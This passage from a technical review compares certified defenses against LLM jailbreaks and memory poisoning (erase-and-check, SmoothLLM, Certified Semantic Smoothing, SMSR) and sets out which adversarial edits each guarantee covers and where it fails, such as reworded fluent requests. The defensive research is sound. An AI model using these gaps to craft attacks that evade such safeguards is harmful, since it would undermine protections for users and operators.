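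The number of checks grows quickly if the added tokens can be anywhere. For a 50-token request with three tokens inserted at unknown places, the program has to try every way of erasing up to three of the 53 tokens, which gives 24,858 versions to check. The certificate still covers only insertions, because erasing tokens cannot restore a word of the original request that the adversary has replaced.

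The guarantee does not cover reworded requests. When Pratap and colleagues tested harmful requests written as ordinary, fluent text, erasing more tokens did not change how often they succeeded, because they contained no added string to remove.

### Other certificates for language models

SmoothLLM, by Robey and colleagues, changes random characters in copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the responses. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Certified Semantic Smoothing, which hides random tokens in the user's part of the prompt and leaves the system's instructions intact. *SMSR* (2026) applies the masking argument to an LLM agent's stored memories. The table classifies these methods and those above by the edits their certificates address.

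| Method | Edits addressed | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| CluCERT | Word substitutions in a shortened text | The proof doesn't fit the synonym replacements |
| SelfDenoise | Word substitutions | No certificate for jailbreaks |
| Certified Semantic Smoothing | Token substitutions in the user's text | The published condition is too weak |
| Erase-and-check | Up to d inserted tokens | Protects only the detection of harmful prompts |
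| SmoothLLM | No fixed set of edits | Depends on an assumption about the attack |
| SMSR | A limited number of memory entries | Covers memory, not the user's prompt |

SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that an added string stops working once at least k of its characters change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the resulting formula for the defense's success probability. For example, if each altered copy defeats the attack with probability 0.8, at least half of ten copies do so with probability 0.994. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the assumption by allowing the string to keep working with a small probability ε. Both guarantees depend on how easily character changes break the attack, which the defender can't know for a new attack.

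Cheng and colleagues include insertions and deletions in their description of the adversary, but their distance compares tokens position by position and so counts only substitutions. They hide tokens by preventing the model from attending to them, because deleting them would shift the positions of the remaining tokens and could confuse the model.

Their condition for a certified radius is p_A − p_B > 1 − 2q, where q is the probability that a copy shows none of the altered tokens. The usual masking argument requires p_A − p_B > 2 − 2q. With p_A = 0.6, p_B = 0.4 and q = 0.55, their condition holds and the usual one fails. In this case, 45% of the copies show an altered token, and if all of those copies had voted for the top class, the adversary could reduce its share from 60% to 15%. Their experiments don't depend on this condition. On Llama-3, the defense reduced the success rate of one type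 of attack from 84.2% to 1.2%.

SMSR counts edits in whole memory entries, so a long poisoned passage in one entry counts the same as a single altered word. This measure fits an attacker who can add only a few entries but can write anything in them.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also covers the full edit distance ball, using the CERT-ED certificate for edits of every type. It adds a proxy certificate that covers only insertions and requires less computation. Its title describes the proxy's guarantees as "marginal", which usually means they hold on average over inputs rather than for each one.
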